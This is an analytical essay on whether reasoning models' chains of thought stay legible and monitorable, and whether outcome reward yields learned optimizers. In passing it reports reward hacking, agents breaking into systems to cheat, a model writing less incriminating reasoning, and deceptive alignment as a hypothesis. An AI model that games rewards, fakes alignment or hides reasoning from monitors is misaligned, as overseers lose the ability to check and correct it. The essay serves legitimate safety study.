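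DeepSeek's penalty for moving away from a reference model did little to limit changes in vocabulary over the whole run, because DeepSeek replaced the reference every 400 steps. If an odd word became 30% more common in each of the run's 26 stages of 400 steps, it would end up about 900 times as common as at the start, even though the model had never moved far from its latest reference. Training therefore allowed large changes in vocabulary, but may not have produced them.

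Monitoring also requires the text to be complete as well as readable. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, distinguish legibility from coverage, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. A chain of thought can have either property without the other, so one that is easy to read may still leave out a step that mattered.

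### A private language?

Within days of R1-Zero's release, the ARC Prize Foundation tested it on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new case. The foundation's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero scored 14% and R1 15.8%, and that R1-Zero used nearly twice as many tokens. It also suggests that R1-Zero's training can create an "internal domain specific language" in tokens. In programming, a domain-specific language is a small language built for one kind of task, such as searching a database.

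ARC Prize gave no example of a private code, though the phrase suggests one. It found "little to no evidence of incoherence" in R1-Zero's work on the puzzles, and concluded that in subjects where answers are easy to check, a model can learn to reason legibly without demonstrations. It also called ordinary language a domain-specific language for reasoning. In that loose sense, a model that settled on certain phrases for certain steps would have its own language, which people could still read.

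A stronger claim would need evidence that a word carries the same unusual meaning from one response to the next and that replacing it disrupts the reasoning. ARC Prize's scores don't test either. Its finding that the text was coherent is more informative, but it may not extend to other subjects. ARC Prize noted that its puzzles resemble the mathematics and code on which DeepSeek had trained the model, and DeepSeek had listed poor readability among R1-Zero's problems.

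### Jose's measurements

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Arun Jose, 2025) compared 14 models. In the main test for R1, the model answered 100 science questions from GPQA Diamond three times each, without seeing the multiple-choice options. GPT-4o then gave each chain of thought an illegibility score.

R1-Zero averaged 4.59, R1 4.30 and Alibaba's QwQ 3.78, while Claude models were notably more legible. The worst passages mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters, yet the final responses were perfectly coherent. Reasoning was less legible on harder questions. Among models trained the same way, the larger ones also tended to be harder to read.

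To test whether the models used the unreadable text, Jose cut off their reasoning at a legibility threshold and made them answer from what came before. Accuracy fell by 53%. This suggests the later text was useful, but the cut also removed any readable reasoning that followed and the chance to keep working on the problem. Cutting readable chains of thought at the same points would show how much of the loss came from stopping early.

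In another test, which avoids that problem, Jose sampled 100 responses to each of 100 questions and checked whether the more legible ones were right more often. Legibility had very little relationship to accuracy overall, although accuracy rose with legibility on many questions and fell on many others.

Some of that variation is probably chance. If a model gets a question right half the time, and we compare its 50 most legible responses with its 50 least legible, the difference in accuracy has a standard error of 10 percentage points. About a third of questions would show a gap of more than 10 points even if legibility made no difference. The test doesn't support the idea that unreadable text is a more effective language for reasoning.

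### Was the model running properly?

Jose accessed R1 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to companies that host AI models. The blogger nostalgebraist had used R1 a lot through the same service and found its reasoning fluent even on hard questions. To nostalgebraist, the nonsense in Jose's examples looked like the output of a badly configured host. Jose replied that the hosts with readable output seemed to be those that labelled their copies of R1 as quantized, meaning they stored the model's parameters less precisely to save memory. This reply put the criticism in doubt, as nostalgebraist acknowledged in a note added to the original comment.

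In April 2026 nostalgebraist added a second note pointing to stronger evidence. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (nostalgebraist, 2026) reports a rerun of the R1 experiment using Jose's code on a different host. Both hosts appear to have used the same 8-bit quantization.

| R1's responses | Original host | New host |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.30 | 2.28 |
| Illegibility of 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
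| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The remaining answers were partly correct. On questions where the original responses had an average illegibility score of 7 or more, 78% of the original answers were wrong, compared with 48% of the new host's. If the original host had been running R1 correctly, the new host's responses should not have been both easier to read and more accurate.

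Jose found the rerun convincing and accepted that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its conclusions. Jose had also heard from others that the judge gave inflated scores to reasoning that was hard to follow but still legible. But Jose still thought that writing unreadable text can help a model more than writing nothing, even if clearer text would help more. The rerun did not test this, as nostalgebraist agreed.

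A faulty host could also explain two of the patterns in the original study. Suppose each token has a 0.1% chance of setting off a passage of nonsense. A 200-token final answer would have no nonsense 82% of the time, but a 5,000-token chain of thought would have none less than 1% of the time. The reasoning would usually look garbled and the answer would usually look fine. Harder questions lead to longer reasoning, so they would also seem to make the reasoning less legible.

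The rerun did not include R1-Zero, but it casts doubt on that model's score too. DeepSeek had trained R1 on readable examples partly to fix R1-Zero's problems, yet the two scored almost the same in the original study. If hosting caused most of R1's illegibility, it may have caused much of R1-Zero's. DeepSeek's complaint about poor readability is still evidence that R1-Zero had a problem, but not of how common or severe the problem was.

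The scoring method adds further uncertainty. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* (2026) reports trouble reproducing illegible reasoning in open models and describes the limits of using a language model as the judge. Different judges can give the same text different scores, and some may penalise Chinese words that make sense in context. Such a judge would count R1-Zero's language mixing as illegible even where a bilingual reader could follow it without difficulty.

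### How training could produce unreadable text

Hosting cannot explain all of the strange reasoning, because developers have also found it in models running on their own systems. Outcome reward could contribute in several ways, and how useful the text is depends on which of them apply.

#### Compression

Dense notation might fit more reasoning into fewer tokens. Training would reinforce it if it helped responses finish within the length limit, or if the developer penalised length. This probably doesn't explain why R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read, because its training had no length penalty and its responses grew much longer.

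DeepSeek-V3.2, a later model, is a better test because DeepSeek trained it with a length penalty. On logic puzzles, its reasoning becomes more clipped as it goes on. It drops verbs and spaces, and shortens the names of the animals in the puzzle. The length penalty may have encouraged this terse style, but many of the abbreviations don't save tokens. "Dog" is one token and "Dg" is two, and the same is true of "Fish" and "Fs". One passage takes 92 tokens in this shorthand and 89 with the words written out.

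#### Imitation of human notes

The failed abbreviations make more sense if the model is imitating the rough notes that people write for themselves. On this view, the style comes from pretraining and seems odd mainly because most published writing is more polished.

Spelling mistakes provide another clue. In one chain of thought, a model wrote the Chinese phrase for "also don't know" with the wrong last character. The right and wrong characters are both pronounced *dào*, so a person typing phonetically could easily choose the wrong one. A language model doesn't type, so it probably learned the mistake from text that people typed. We wouldn't expect such errors in a newly invented language.

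This is good evidence about where some shorthand came from, but reinforcement learning could still have made it more common, just as it could have with reflection already in the base model.

#### Uncorrected drift

Harmless drift may explain R1-Zero's language mixing, and it could affect the rest of the model's wording too. If so, a developer should be able to restore ordinary language with little loss of performance, much as DeepSeek's consistency reward kept a small model in one language without lowering its mathematics score.

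#### Reinforced leftovers

Useless text can also spread when it appears in responses that earn a reward, because GRPO gives every token in a response equal credit. But a meaningless phrase still has to accompany useful reasoning or, by chance, appear more often in the sampled responses that earn a reward than in those that don't.

Meta reported a similar problem when training CWM, a model for writing code. Gibberish usually earned lower rewards and became rarer at first, but it could increase later, after some successful responses contained it. The problem was most noticeable in software tasks with many steps.

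Such leftovers can be hard to remove. If a model has learned to continue its reasoning after a meaningless phrase, deleting the phrase gives it an unfamiliar context and may lower its accuracy. So a drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the deleted text carried hidden information.

After accounting for the effects of hosting and language mixing, the simplest explanation for any illegibility that remains in R1-Zero's reasoning is drift that training didn't correct. The evidence is too thin to rule out that some of the illegible text is left over from training and no longer useful, but there is little sign that it is a useful way of compressing the reasoning.

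### The odd vocabulary of o3

OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model released in 2025, is the best-known case of a chain of thought moving away from ordinary English. In extracts from its reasoning, words such as "marinade", "overshadow", "vantage" and "illusions" appear where they make no apparent sense. On GPQA questions, "overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often as in ordinary web text, which a few unusual samples can't explain.

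Some of o3's unusual terms seem to have a meaning. The model uses "watchers" for those who might check its behaviour, and "Redwood", apparently after the safety organisation Redwood Research, in reasoning that a task may be a test of how it responds to oversight. These terms are closer to a private language than anything reported for R1-Zero, but they are still jargon, a few English words with specialised meanings that a reader can learn from enough examples.

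Other passages look useless. When a user asked o3 to work out the meaning of a string of words it often used, it tried letter counts, synonyms and ciphers, then wrote the string 14 times in a row before moving on. The test suggests that the words had no meaning the model could state. It is weaker evidence that they had no function, because a model may not be able to explain how its own text affects its later computation.

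Safety training seems to have caused most of the repetition in o3's chains of thought, although many people attributed both the repetition and the unusual vocabulary to reinforcement learning on outcomes. In that safety training, OpenAI fine-tuned o3 on examples that included chains of thought. A few transcripts from before that stage later became public. They contain much less repetition, but they still have the unusual vocabulary and read rather like someone's private notes, so the change in vocabulary began before safety training.

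Some researchers think outcome reward will change the meanings of words in a model's reasoning unless the developer prevents it. Sceptics reply that o3 is unusual, since the reasoning of several more capable models is much closer to ordinary English. Most developers don't disclose how directly they train the text of the chain of thought, so readable reasoning might mean that outcome reward is harmless or that the developer corrected its effects.

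R1-Zero is a particularly useful comparison because DeepSeek didn't reward it for readable reasoning or give it later safety training. Its coherent work on ARC Prize's puzzles is evidence that outcome reward doesn't inevitably produce text like o3's. The trillion-parameter model that Tang and colleagues trained is further evidence, because it began dividing its solutions into numbered steps with headings. Neither case rules out reasoning becoming harder to read on longer or less familiar tasks, where a model writes much more before it receives a reward.

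### Readability in leading models

In October 2025, Emmons and colleagues instructed a language model to score the chains of thought of several leading models for legibility and coverage. They checked the scores by deliberately damaging some of the chains. On difficult benchmarks, the leading models scored highly for both, so o3's style had not become the norm.

Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are one model with different safeguards, describes the model's reasoning as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models. The usual problem was jargon or a clipped style, but a few passages were almost completely illegible.

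Anthropic also reviewed several hundred thousand transcripts from the model's training. In a few types of task that required very long responses, the model began using invented jargon, strange punctuation and emojis. It usually returned to a normal style shortly before using a tool or answering a person.

The worst case was a card puzzle. Near the end of training, the model began in understandable language, but in most episodes with long reasoning, the text gradually became incomprehensible. The published extract is a dense string of card symbols, arrows and skulls, with a German curse and a long "AAAAAAAAAAAARGH". Readers can still decode parts of it. The puzzle resembles the solitaire game FreeCell, in which players can park cards in spare cells. "K♣→t2" appears to mean moving the king of clubs to the second column, "celled" appears to mean parked in a cell, and the skulls appear to mark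 dead ends.

This is very different from the random words in Jose's R1 examples. It looks like working notation that became too dense for an outsider to follow, and task length seems to matter a great deal. However, Anthropic's example shows a change within single responses, which doesn't have to result from steady drift throughout training.

Three months later, the measurements had improved slightly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports scores for "illegible thinking", which it defines as thinking text that is unlike a human's and hard to follow. Another Claude model, Mythos 5, judged about 4,100 test investigations of each model. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly worse than Opus 5, a model from July, but better than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5.

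These scores don't show a steady decline in readability from one release to the next. However, Anthropic acknowledges that the tests have limited coverage of very long tasks, so the scores may miss the worst cases. The Mythos 5 card puzzle suggests that illegible reasoning is most likely on very long tasks.

OpenAI's models show no simple trend either. The safety organisation Apollo Research found that 0.55% of the tokens in GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning were in non-Latin scripts, about 34 times the rate for GPT-5. Many of the foreign words made sense in context, so the higher rate reflects a change in style more than a change in how much a reader could understand.

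OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) reported that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information. OpenAI found no evidence of steganography, the hiding of reasoning inside text that appears to be about something else. Ordinary sentences are also less useful to a monitor if they omit what the model is doing, so the decline in monitorability is not evidence of a private language.

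A model's design, rather than outcome reward, may make its reasoning harder to read. The news site Forkast attributes Astra's less legible traces to "recurrent depth", a design in which a model can repeat parts of its internal computation. More of the reasoning could then happen without appearing as text. OpenAI's safety overview does not mention this design, so the explanation needs firmer support.

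*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) gives more reason for concern. It tested whether weaker models could finish a task when given incomplete chains of thought from stronger ones, a measure it calls transfer utility. Across 85,000 chains of thought from 12 reasoning models, those from the most accurate and the most efficient models ranked lowest on this measure.

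Highly capable models may skip steps that a weaker reader needs, even when every sentence is grammatical, much as a skilled mathematician leaves out steps that a student would need. This matters because developers often use weaker models as monitors. But Roytburg and colleagues compared finished models with different training, so their result doesn't isolate the effect of outcome reward.

### Keeping reasoning readable

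Developers can influence readability before, during and after reinforcement learning. R1's fluent reasoning in nostalgebraist's rerun suggests that DeepSeek's readable examples and consistency reward worked well, although no one has measured R1-Zero as carefully for comparison.

Claude's readability also has several possible causes. Anthropic has said it used to reward the chain of thought directly and stopped with the Claude 4.5 models. Those newer models still learned from the reasoning of earlier ones before reinforcement learning, so they may have inherited a readable style. Anthropic also accidentally exposed the chain of thought to the reward system in some later training episodes. The contrast between Claude and R1-Zero in Jose's study therefore can't isolate the effect of outcome reward.

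Training the reasoning text directly seems to have increased repetition in o3. It could also teach a model to write reasoning that looks clear and harmless but leaves out the parts a monitor most needs to see. A legibility score would then improve while the written reasoning became less complete, so developers who train for readable reasoning need to measure both legibility and completeness.

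## Are the behaviours evidence of learned optimization?

R1-Zero's self-corrections raise the worry that a model searching for ways to reach a goal might have a goal its developers never chose. This worry is separate from the one raised by text that is hard to read.

### What makes a model an optimizer

The usual version of this worry comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues' *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They call a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". Learned optimization, or mesa-optimization, occurs when training produces a model that is itself an optimizer.

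Every training run contains an optimizer, the learning algorithm, which searches for parameters that do better on the training objective. The trained network may or may not run a search of its own when someone uses it. Hubinger and colleagues compare a network that doesn't search to a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle because its designer searched for a way to do so. Such a network can still classify images very accurately without weighing options.

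Under this definition, whether a model is an optimizer depends on which algorithm it runs, so good results can't show that it is one. Hubinger said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that he and his co-authors had defined optimization "in a very mechanistic way".

If a model does search, its objective may differ from the one used in training, because programmers write only the training objective. Suppose developers train an agent to reach the door in a maze, and every door in training is red. An agent that aims for doors and an agent that aims for red things will earn the same reward. In a maze with a blue door and some red objects, the second agent will skilfully make its way to a red object instead of the door. As *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, the learned objective only has to agree with the training objective on the training data.

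The definition has weak points. Hubinger and colleagues assume that a system that searches will have a coherent objective, but they say in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for one. Other alignment researchers have objected that it isn't obvious what "internal search" means in a neural network. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, a separately published part of the 2019 work, concedes that it would be hard to tell whether a given model is a mesa-optimizer.

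It also suggests that varied tasks could favour a learned optimizer, which works out what to do in each new case. Tic-tac-toe doesn't require search, because a few fixed rules are enough to play it perfectly. Competition mathematics looks like a more varied task, which is one reason to take the argument about R1-Zero seriously.

### The argument from R1-Zero

The argument has four steps:

1. DeepSeek rewarded right answers in the right format and left the method open.
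2. Training strengthened procedures that nobody had specified, such as checking a result and starting again.
3. These procedures propose candidates, test them and discard the failures, which is a form of search.
4. Outcome reward can therefore favour models that search, and since the reward doesn't fix the standard they search by, that standard could be one of their own.

Several writers have made parts of this argument. In the review that Willison excerpted, Karpathy wrote that models learn strategies "for going back and forth to figure things out", and pointed to the R1 paper for examples. In January 2025, Zvi wrote of R1-Zero's training that you give the model an objective and "it figures out on its own how to get there". *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) cites DeepSeek's models as examples of GRPO leading to "in-context search behavior". The survey *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning*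 (2026) describes reinforcement learning for reasoning partly as "learning to search".

None of them concludes that R1-Zero has an objective of its own. Karpathy wrote only that the strategies look like reasoning to humans, and Zvi meant the objective the developers supplied.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, comes closer to the conclusion, but about other systems. In *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* (2026), he argues that an AI that chooses its actions by reinforcement learning or by search and planning will tend to become ruthless. One danger he describes is goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns from past results which outcomes count as good, then misjudges a new kind of outcome. This resembles the red door case. But Byrnes says his argument mostly doesn't apply to today's language models, because he thinks most of their behaviour comes from imitation.

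### Useful thinking without search

The premises about training are mostly sound, although the evidence that R1-Zero came to backtrack more is thin.

A new and effective habit in R1-Zero is evidence of a search during training, which nobody disputes, but it doesn't show that the model itself found the habit by searching. Byrnes retells a story about a student who used an evolutionary algorithm to make a program for playing five-in-a-row on an unlimited board. The program won by requesting moves so far away that its opponent crashed. The evolutionary algorithm had found this trick by trying many programs and keeping those that won, so the winning program could have been a simple rule for naming distant squares. GRPO similarly tried millions of responses and strengthened what went with success.

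*When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (Hanna and Corrado, 2025) shows mathematically how reward can teach a system to think without teaching it to search. The paper defines a thought as an action that earns no reward and doesn't affect the outside world, but changes the agent's own state. For a language model, this means writing another token of reasoning.

Their example is an agent on a row of ten positions with a reward at the far right. The agent has two thought states, one in which it always moves left and one in which it always moves right, and it starts in the left-moving state. Each step of delay reduces the value of the reward by 10%. When the agent is five moves from the goal, moving left earns nothing, while spending one step to switch state and then moving right is worth 0.9⁵, or 0.59. The agent therefore learns to think, by switching state, before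 it moves. With more training, it stops thinking and learns to move right immediately, which is worth 0.9⁴, or 0.66.

Hanna and Corrado prove that, in their model, an exact learning update replaces an action with a thought only if

$$v(s,\tau')>v(s,\tau).$$

Here *s* is the agent's situation, τ is its current thought state, and τ′ is the state the thought would lead to. The function *v* is the agent's expected reward if it carries on with its existing habits. Thinking raises this expected reward when it moves the agent from a worse habit to a better one it already has.

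A thought can be described as improving the agent's policy before it acts, even when the agent never predicts and compares the consequences of several options. R1-Zero could have learned to write "wait" in the same way, because the word leads to text that more often ends in a right answer. A useful pause therefore doesn't show that the model is searching.

### Search written out in text

Some chains of thought contain a search in the ordinary sense. The small Qwen model that Gandhi and colleagues trained on Countdown proposed candidate solutions, tested them and followed a rule for when to stop. It continued to do all three after it no longer commented on its attempts.

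The evidence for R1-Zero is weaker but supports the same conclusion. In the "aha moment", the model restarts its solution, though the excerpt ends before it compares any results. Many of the checks that researchers have counted in reasoning models only confirm an earlier answer, and a check that considers no alternative is hardly a search. It is fair to say that R1-Zero sometimes searches in its text, but this doesn't mean that every "wait" marks a new candidate.

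"Search" can also mean exploring several chains of thought in parallel, which R1-Zero didn't do. ARC Prize listed the model under "no search" because it wrote a single chain of thought from beginning to end. It listed an early version of OpenAI's o3 under search and sampling, and that system used an average of 335,000 tokens even at its low setting, compared with R1-Zero's 11,000. Zvi notes that DeepSeek also tried Monte Carlo tree search, a method of exploring branching solutions, and reported that it didn't work. Any search in R1-Zero's responses therefore had to take place one token after another.

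Whether R1-Zero meets the definition of an optimizer depends on whether the system includes the text it generates. Much of the search happens outside the network itself, which computes one token at a time. If the growing text counts as part of the system, both the candidates and the objective can be read there.

But that objective comes from the user. If the user asks R1-Zero to solve an equation, the test of a candidate answer is whether it satisfies the equation. If the next question asks for the shortest route between two towns, the test is the length of the route. These transcripts show the model choosing how to search, but they provide no evidence that it searches by a standard of its own.

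The model that writes out the search also doesn't need much training on rewards. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3-4B-Base with a version trained from it by GRPO. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then let the base model write, but used the trained model's top token wherever the two models' top tokens differed. These replacements, at about 4% of positions, raised the base model's accuracy to 18.4%.

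The base model thus wrote 96% of the text in responses that were nearly as successful as the trained model's. The few replacements had large effects because the base model continued from text that included them, and the responses almost doubled in length. In one example problem, the base model misses that two families of solutions overlap, while the combined system checks for the overlap and gets the right answer. A network trained only to predict text can evidently carry out most of such a check. Reinforcement learning contributed mainly through a small number of decisions about what to write next.

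### Search inside the network

Those decisions could themselves result from a search that never appears in the text. In principle, a network's activations, the numbers it computes before each token, could represent several possible continuations and an estimate of how well each would turn out. One model might therefore plan inside its activations while writing plain, confident prose, and another might write pages of trial and error while only recognising which kind of sentence should come next.

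Reinforcement learning can produce internal planning in at least one kind of network. Hanna and Corrado describe a 2025 study in which Bush and colleagues examined the activations of a game-playing agent. Its architecture was meant to encourage planning, but its training didn't include a planning procedure. The agent had learned to propose and evaluate sequences of future actions internally. This internal search is the kind of evidence needed to meet Hubinger and colleagues' definition, but a specialised game-playing network differs greatly from a language model that has first learned to imitate human writing.

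Research on language models is consistent with more than one explanation. Venhoff and colleagues steered base models with choices taken from trained ones, and they describe what the trained models had learned as a heuristic for when to use each kind of step. Using a heuristic doesn't require looking ahead. An experienced mathematician, for example, may feel that it is time to check a special case without first imagining how the rest of the proof would go.

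Zhang and colleagues found that the heuristic can't be very crude, at least in their model, because the trained model had learned something about which step suits which situation. Making the base model start with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35% of the gain by itself. The trained model's later choices added another 5.2 percentage points of accuracy, and none of the fixed rules they tried for inserting words such as "Wait" had the same benefit. Using the base model's own first choice where the two models disagreed didn't help much either.

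Neither experiment shows how the trained model makes its choices. Both take the choice from the trained model and pass it to the base model, so the results would be the same whether the choice came from a hidden search or a well-trained intuition. Intuition is only a guess, but it seems the simpler explanation because models already learn to recognise familiar kinds of situations during pretraining.

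There is even less evidence about R1-Zero itself. DeepSeek published scores, word counts and transcripts, none of which show what the network computes between tokens. A commenter on Byrnes's essay *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026) points out that ordinary language in the chain of thought is weak evidence about how far training changed the model's "latent evaluations and control policy between token emissions". Internal search in R1-Zero is therefore possible but undemonstrated.

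### A lasting objective

Alignment researchers worry about search mainly because a model could use it to pursue the same objective across different situations and find new ways to achieve it. A chess program also searches, but they don't worry that it will pursue goals outside chess.

Each question gives R1-Zero's search a target that is gone when the response ends, so these searches don't show that the model has a lasting objective. It could still have a more general one, such as being correct or producing whatever a checking program will accept. The reward would have favoured either, but it would equally have favoured a collection of habits with no general objective, such as reading the question carefully, splitting it into parts and substituting the result back in.

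R1-Zero's behaviour on other tasks slightly favours the view that it learned a collection of habits rather than an objective. A model with a strong general aim of satisfying whoever sets the task should not have become worse at following instructions, as R1-Zero did. A model with some other aim might have failed in a consistent direction, but nothing DeepSeek reports suggests that. The results look like those of a model that had practised one kind of task and neglected the rest. This evidence is weak because a model could have an objective but lack the skill to pursue it outside mathematics and code.

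### Are these just human habits?

The most common objection to inferring goals from R1-Zero's behaviour is that the model learned to write by predicting human text, and people check, backtrack and start again. Zvi's reaction to the "aha moment" was "isn't this to be expected?", since basic problem-solving strategies appear throughout the training data. A model that applies them to a user's problem is doing what it learned from that data.

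Byrnes argues more broadly for the importance of imitation. He imagines a task that a randomly chosen way of writing would practically never accomplish. Pretraining raises the chance of success to 0.1%, and reinforcement learning then raises it to 90%. We can measure each improvement in bits, where one bit is a doubling of the chance. In his made-up figures, pretraining accounts for 322 bits, and reinforcement learning, which multiplies the chance by 900, accounts for about 10. On this measure, nearly all of what the model needs comes from imitation, even though reinforcement learning turns a model that almost always fails into one that usually succeeds.

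Imitation can also explain behaviour that looks goal-directed. In the discussion below the essay, Byrnes gives the example of a base model that continues "I'm cold" with a plan to put on a coat, which he doesn't count as a true goal. But if the model could use tools, the same prediction could become an action that does pursue an end, and the action would still derive from human text.

The reply is that outcome reward strengthens whichever habits go with success, wherever they came from. People's writing contains careful checking, lazy guessing, honesty and deceit, so training could strengthen any of them. Zvi makes this point himself when he compares surprise at R1-Zero's strategies with surprise at deceptive models, and remarks that deception too is "ubiquitous in humans and in human written content". If deception earns reward, training will strengthen it without anyone having to invent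 it.

A small change can also have a large effect. Another commenter on Byrnes's essay argues that goals and general methods of reasoning may take very little information to specify, while pretraining mostly supplies facts that have no bearing on alignment. The commenter notes that a complete reinforcement learning program fits in about 500 lines of Python. In a more extreme case, changing a single sign makes a program that maximises a score minimise it instead. We can therefore learn where a model's knowledge came from by counting bits, but not which part of training produced its aims.

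Byrnes doesn't think imitation makes reinforcement learning safe. He expects reinforcement learning to reward the relentless pursuit of a high score by any available means, and to dilute the more humane tendencies that a model gets from human text, though he says it is unclear how fast this happens. A comment on his earlier essay *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* suggests that an optimist would instead expect such training to produce goal-seekers with human-like goals, because it builds on imitation. R1-Zero's results can't show which expectation is right, because the model had little to gain from deceit where a program checked its answers.

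The reply refutes the view that copied habits must be harmless. But it isn't enough to defend the original argument, because selecting habits is different from creating an objective. Training could make a model check its work in nearly every response without giving it any aim beyond answering the current question.

The imitation objection does not rule out learned optimization. *Deep Learning for Physicists* points out that learned optimization could arise from next-word prediction as well as from reinforcement learning. Working out what a person with a certain aim would do may help a model predict the next line of a chess commentary or a proof. If DeepSeek-V3-Base had already learned to search internally for this reason, R1-Zero could have inherited the search along with the phrases. R1-Zero would then be an optimizer, but its behaviour would not be evidence that outcome reward had made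 it one.

### What would reveal a separate objective?

Mathematics with checked answers is a poor place to look. Suppose we compare two hypotheses, that a model has a separate objective and that it has only good problem-solving habits. Evidence changes the odds between them according to

$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\frac{P(\text{behaviour}\mid\text{separate objective})}{P(\text{behaviour}\mid\text{habits only})}.$$

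If both hypotheses predict that the model will solve 78% of AIME problems, the likelihood ratio is 1, and its score doesn't change the odds between them. Thousands more correct answers wouldn't change them either. Nor would the model's checks of its own working, since avoiding mistakes in algebra would serve almost any objective that training had favoured.

A model that understood it was being trained would be harder still to assess, because it could behave as its developers wished during training so that they wouldn't change its objective. Researchers call this deceptive alignment. Nothing reported about R1-Zero suggests that it did this, but good behaviour on the training questions couldn't rule it out.

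A better test would separate goals that training rewarded together, as the blue door does in the maze. In mathematics, the correct answer and the answer in the key are nearly always the same. A researcher could give the model a problem along with a wrong answer described as the one the checker will accept. The model would tend to give the wrong answer if it aimed to satisfy the checker, and the right one if it aimed to solve the problem. These goals separate more naturally in programming, where a program can pass an incomplete set of tests without solving the problem.

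One surprising result would not be enough to show learned optimization, because a habit can outlast its usefulness without serving a goal. A person who moves house may reach for a light switch on the wrong side of the door for weeks. Similarly, if the trillion-parameter model that Tang and colleagues trained kept breaking off its reasoning to guess when there was no length limit, the behaviour would no longer earn reward, but it could persist out of habit.

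Flexibility distinguishes a goal from a habit like this. If researchers blocked the model's usual route to an end, in a setting where that end earned no reward, and the model found another route, a fixed habit would be a much less likely explanation. Hubinger and colleagues separate the objective that a system's behaviour appears to serve from the one it uses in its search. To establish the objective used in the search, researchers would also have to find where the network represents it and show that altering this representation changes what the model pursues while leaving its skills intact.

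Reward hacking is evidence of a separate objective only if it continues where it earns no reward. A model that exploits a flaw in its reward, as DeepSeek's did with the helpfulness judge, is still doing what training rewarded, even if it seems to be pursuing its own goal. In *Four LLM loss functions, four flavors of LLM misalignment* (2026), Byrnes argues that automatic checkers tend to produce "literal genie" behaviour, in which a model does whatever satisfies the check, even things its developers would never have wanted. He cites recent incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems to cheat on a task.

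Byrnes adds that he is describing how models behave and not any deep motivations behind it, "if indeed the latter exists at all". The same caution applies to R1-Zero. DeepSeek released the model's parameters, so other researchers can run tests like these on it, and the simple rules it learned from would make it an unusually clean subject.
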